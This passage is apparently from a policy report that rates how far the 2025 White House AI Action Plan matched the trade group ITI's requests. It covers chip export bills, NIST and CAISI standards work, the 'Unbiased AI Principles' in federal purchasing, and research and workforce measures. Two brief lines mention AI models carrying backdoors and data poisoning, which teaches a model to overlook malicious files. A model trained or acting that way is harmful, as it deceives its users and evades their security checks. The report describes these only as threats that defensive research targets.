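ITI's letter did not get the bills removed. On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was moving towards a consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). By then Nvidia was at the centre of a scandal over chief executive Jensen Huang's affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Huang says he does not believe. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reported that Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips.

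Scott endorsed the measures for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed.

The negotiated version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that Faisal described would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in foreign data centres. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Negotiators softened its servicing rules so that companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, could service restricted machines in China with US permission. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

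As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include all three bills in the final defence package but had not yet released it, and none was law.

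## Technical standards, government purchasing and the smaller requests

On most of ITI's remaining requests, such as how agencies buy AI and what data they share, the White House could act without Congress.

### Voluntary standards and regulation

A technical standard describes an agreed way of doing something, such as testing an AI system or recording its risks. Company engineers usually write standards in committees with academics and officials. Companies adopt them because customers expect it, or because it saves them from inventing their own method. A regulation, by contrast, binds everyone it covers, and the government can penalise a company that ignores it.

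A voluntary standard can become nearly mandatory over time. Suppose a committee agrees on a method for managing AI risks. Hospitals might start to require it in their contracts, and a legislature might later accept it as proof that a company took reasonable care. Few suppliers could then ignore the method, even though no law required it. Companies therefore have a good reason to send staff to the committees that write standards.

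The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates US work on standards, defended this system in its own response to OSTP. ANSI (2025) asked for "private-sector-led standardization efforts" with government as one participant among several. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted "voluntary, harmonized, flexible" standards, Biometric Update reported. The Roundtable cited the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a good example.

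MeriTalk reported that ITI and ADI both asked for regulation to be aligned with industry best practices. This was the ITI request closest to technical standards in MeriTalk's report, which included nothing from ITI about NIST or American delegates to international standards bodies.

ITI's other comments show its position more clearly. It responded to NIST's concept paper for the framework and then to the first two drafts. On the second draft, ITI cited international standards and asked NIST to say more about the risks that arise after a company releases a system, including when the company retires it. In November 2025, after the plan's release, ITI again pointed policymakers to existing frameworks and to industry's leadership on standards, this time in advice on AI agents, as Mitchell (2025) reported in *ITI proposes national AI strategy*.

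### Work for NIST and CAISI

The White House gave NIST a large role in the plan, and much of that role would suit companies that prefer standards to rules. According to the text in ETO AGORA, NIST would bring together companies, officials and academics in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture to develop national standards for AI systems. It would also publish guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations.

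The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit within NIST that evaluates AI models, would do more of the security work:

- It would test the most advanced American models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, in partnership with their developers.
- It would look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems.
- It would study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate".
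- It would help write technical standards for high-security data centres.

None of these recommendations would require an American company to submit a model for testing. But the White House also wrote that regulators should, over time, "explore the use of evaluations in their application of existing law", so a test that begins as voluntary could become part of how a regulator judges a company.

The White House *partly matched* ITI's request to align regulation with industry practice. It wanted industry to help write standards, but it did not recommend that regulators follow those standards.

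The White House wanted the State and Commerce departments to "vigorously advocate" in international bodies for rules that promote innovation and reflect American values. It complained that too many international efforts had produced burdensome regulations or vague "codes of conduct", and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It also included standards in the technology stack it wanted to export. When another country adopts standards that American companies already meet, those companies can sell there without redesigning their products.

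US officials have more direct influence over some of these bodies than others. The International Telecommunication Union is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, so the State Department can take a position there directly. At the International Organization for Standardization, ANSI represents the United States, and officials have to work through its committees. This part of the plan has no label because no known ITI request addresses it.

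### Cutting the AI Risk Management Framework

The White House also told NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". It set no deadline and put the recommendation under a heading on free speech and American values. It also said the AI the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

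Trump gave a fuller version of this reasoning in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the executive order he issued with the plan. He argued that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) replaces a commitment to truth with "preferred outcomes". One of his examples was an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, the Pope and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them.

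The ACLU's general objection to the plan was that people would lose protection from biased and faulty AI tools. This objection also applies to the framework, because companies use it to look for bias. A bank that checks whether its lending model rejects black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances is looking for errors and possible illegal discrimination. If the guidance on such checks disappeared, some companies would probably stop making them.

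The damage depends on how NIST interprets the instruction. The 2023 framework includes managing "harmful bias" in making a system trustworthy, and separately recommends that organisations prioritise diversity among staff who handle AI risks. NIST could delete the advice on staffing and keep the advice on bias. But the executive order describes DEI as including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", so a cautious official might well cut more.

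The administration's example is also an argument against its remedy. The model that altered historical figures was inaccurate, and testing how a model treats race and sex is how to catch such mistakes. Deleting references to diversity does not make a model more accurate, and without the guidance on bias, these mistakes would be harder to find.

ITI's members lose little directly, since the framework is voluntary and companies can keep using the 2023 edition. They could lose more if each administration rewrote the framework, because it would then be less useful as a common reference. The Business Roundtable had valued it as the product of a "robust public-private partnership".

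### Faster federal purchasing

ITI and ADI argued that simpler, faster purchasing would bring in emerging technology companies and so encourage innovation.

Trump's January 2025 order had already told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to revise its memos on AI within 60 days. OMB issued the new versions, one on using AI and one on buying it, on 3 April, less than three weeks after the deadline for comments. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for the slow adoption of AI. By July, the administration had adopted ITI's complaint as official policy.

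In the plan, the White House recommended an "AI procurement toolbox" under the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. The toolbox would let an agency choose among several models while complying with privacy, data and transparency laws, adapt the model it chose, and see a catalogue of how other agencies used AI. An Agriculture Department office that wanted to summarise inspection reports, for example, might find that another agency already had a suitable tool.

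The White House also wanted agencies to share AI tools with each other. It recommended requiring that, as far as practicable, all federal employees whose work could benefit from advanced language models have access to them and training in their use. This would create a lot of new demand for such models, and several of the companies that sell them belong to ITI.

### How the condition on "ideological bias" became binding

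The plan came with a condition that ITI is not known to have requested, that the language models agencies buy be "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025), a law firm's review, treats the ban on "woke" tools as a corollary of the push for rapid purchasing. Trump's order made the condition binding on agencies, and it took effect in three steps:

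1. On 23 July 2025, Trump set out two "Unbiased AI Principles" in the order and gave OMB 120 days to explain how agencies should apply them.
2. On 11 December, three weeks late, OMB issued its guidance. From then on, agencies had to write the principles into every new solicitation or order for a language model.
3. By 11 March 2026, agencies had to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles.

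The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That exception makes compliance fairly easy, because the order lets companies disclose the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) or similar documents.

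Trump's order refers to "ideological dogmas such as DEI", but OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the principle without "such as DEI". On paper, then, an agency should object just as much to a model with a built-in conservative slant.

The condition applies only through contracts, so a company that doesn't sell to federal agencies can ignore the principles. In the order, Trump said the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market.

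### What contractors must now do

OMB tells agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

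An agency can ask for more if it plans a sensitive use, such as a chatbot for the public. It might request system prompts, details of content filters or the results of bias tests. It can also ask about changes a company made to comply with non-federal rules, which would include those of the European Union and states such as Colorado. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where they can.

Agencies should make these terms a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the supplier then pays to remove the model. The rules do not cover national security systems, models that agencies get under free open-source licences, or AI that contractors use for their own administration. OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

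A large developer can meet the minimum mostly with documents it already publishes. A small company that builds another firm's model into its own product has a harder time because it depends on that firm for the documents. OMB told agencies to take this problem into account. Still, such companies are among the newcomers that ITI and ADI said faster purchasing would attract.

Bias is also hard to define. Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote that he did not envy the civil servants who would have to apply the rule, since bias "can be in the eye of the beholder". He pointed out that a model that advises on future weather trends has to draw on climate science. He thought the words "top-down" mattered, because a model can pick up a slant from its training data without anyone intending it. That summer, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI, one of whose models had produced antisemitic responses,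 according to Government Technology's *Reactions Are Mixed as Trump Unveils AI Action Plan*. An official applying the rule would first have to find out whether such responses came from the developer's instructions or from the training data.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called the order's implications for black communities "deeply concerning". In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) argued that OMB's guidance is too weak because it lets suppliers evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. Her criticism is compatible with Withers's, because suppliers may produce many documents that do little to help an agency judge whether a model is neutral.

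GSA has proposed contract terms that could be a bigger burden. They would let agencies integrate AI into government systems "as necessary for any lawful government purpose", according to MeriTalk's *GSA's Proposed AI Contract Policy Faces Resistance From Tech Sector*. ADI, whose members include Amazon Web Services, Google and Palantir, objected that suppliers would have to maintain a "parallel, Government-only product". If ADI is right, the terms would undo much of the benefit of simpler purchasing, since agencies want commercial AI partly because companies have already built it for other customers.

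ITI's purchasing request is *partly matched*. The toolbox would make buying simpler, but the bias condition adds a check to every new purchase of a language model. A rating of *contradicted* would be too harsh, because the condition mainly restricts which models agencies can buy, and most large suppliers can meet the minimum with little trouble.

### Security, data, workers and research

ITI made three related requests on security, and the plan treats each differently. The first was support for secure training methods that protect models from adversarial attacks. In one such attack, data poisoning, an attacker adds corrupted examples to the training data so that the model learns, for example, to overlook a certain kind of malicious file. The White House recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency lead a programme on making AI robust to adversaries, so this request is *matched*.

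The second was to deploy AI tools that detect AI-assisted cyberattacks. In the plan, the White House called such tools "excellent defensive tools", but its recommendations under that heading cover information sharing, through a new centre led by the Department of Homeland Security, and guidance on weaknesses in AI systems. None of them would fund or deploy detection tools, so the request is *partly matched*. The third, support for cryptography, is *absent*.

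ITI and ADI wanted better access to federal datasets, along with digitised records, standard formats and privacy protections. This request is *partly matched*. The White House plan recommended secure computing facilities where researchers could use restricted federal data, an online portal to such data, and minimum quality standards for scientific data used to train AI. It also recommended that OMB finish regulations under a 2018 law that would give statistical agencies easier access to other agencies' data. Scientists and government statisticians would benefit most. A company training a commercial model on old government records would gain much less, because the plan has no programme to digitise them.

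Workforce training is *matched*, in more detail than ITI's request. ITI had asked for education and reskilling, and for incentives for companies to develop talent. The White House recommended making AI skills a core aim of federal education and training funding, and retraining people who lose their jobs to AI. It also wanted the Treasury to clarify that many AI courses qualify as a tax-free benefit from an employer. A clerk whose company reimbursed $2,000 for a qualifying course would owe no income tax on the money, which would otherwise be taxed as wages. This is close to the incentive ITI described, though the tax saving goes first to the worker.

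According to Sam Howell of CNAS, the Biden administration had concentrated on the engineers and technicians who build models and chips, while the Trump administration seemed, from these measures, more interested in people who use AI at work. ITI's phrase "AI talent pipeline" could cover both groups.

ITI also wanted government and business to support AI research together, and industry and universities to cooperate more closely on training workers. The White House recommended working with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme run by the National Science Foundation. It also proposed training programmes that employers would help design. Both requests are *matched*, but they were so broad that almost any joint project would have satisfied them. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS also traces the research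 resource to a 2020 bill, five years before ITI's filing.

ITI was a little more specific about research in its separate May 2025 comment to OSTP. Edwards reported that ITI urged the administration to prioritise long-term investment in AI research. Two months later, the White House recommended in the plan that the forthcoming national research strategy prioritise "theoretical, computational, and experimental research". The two positions agree, but the May comment was not part of the filing, so it gets no label.
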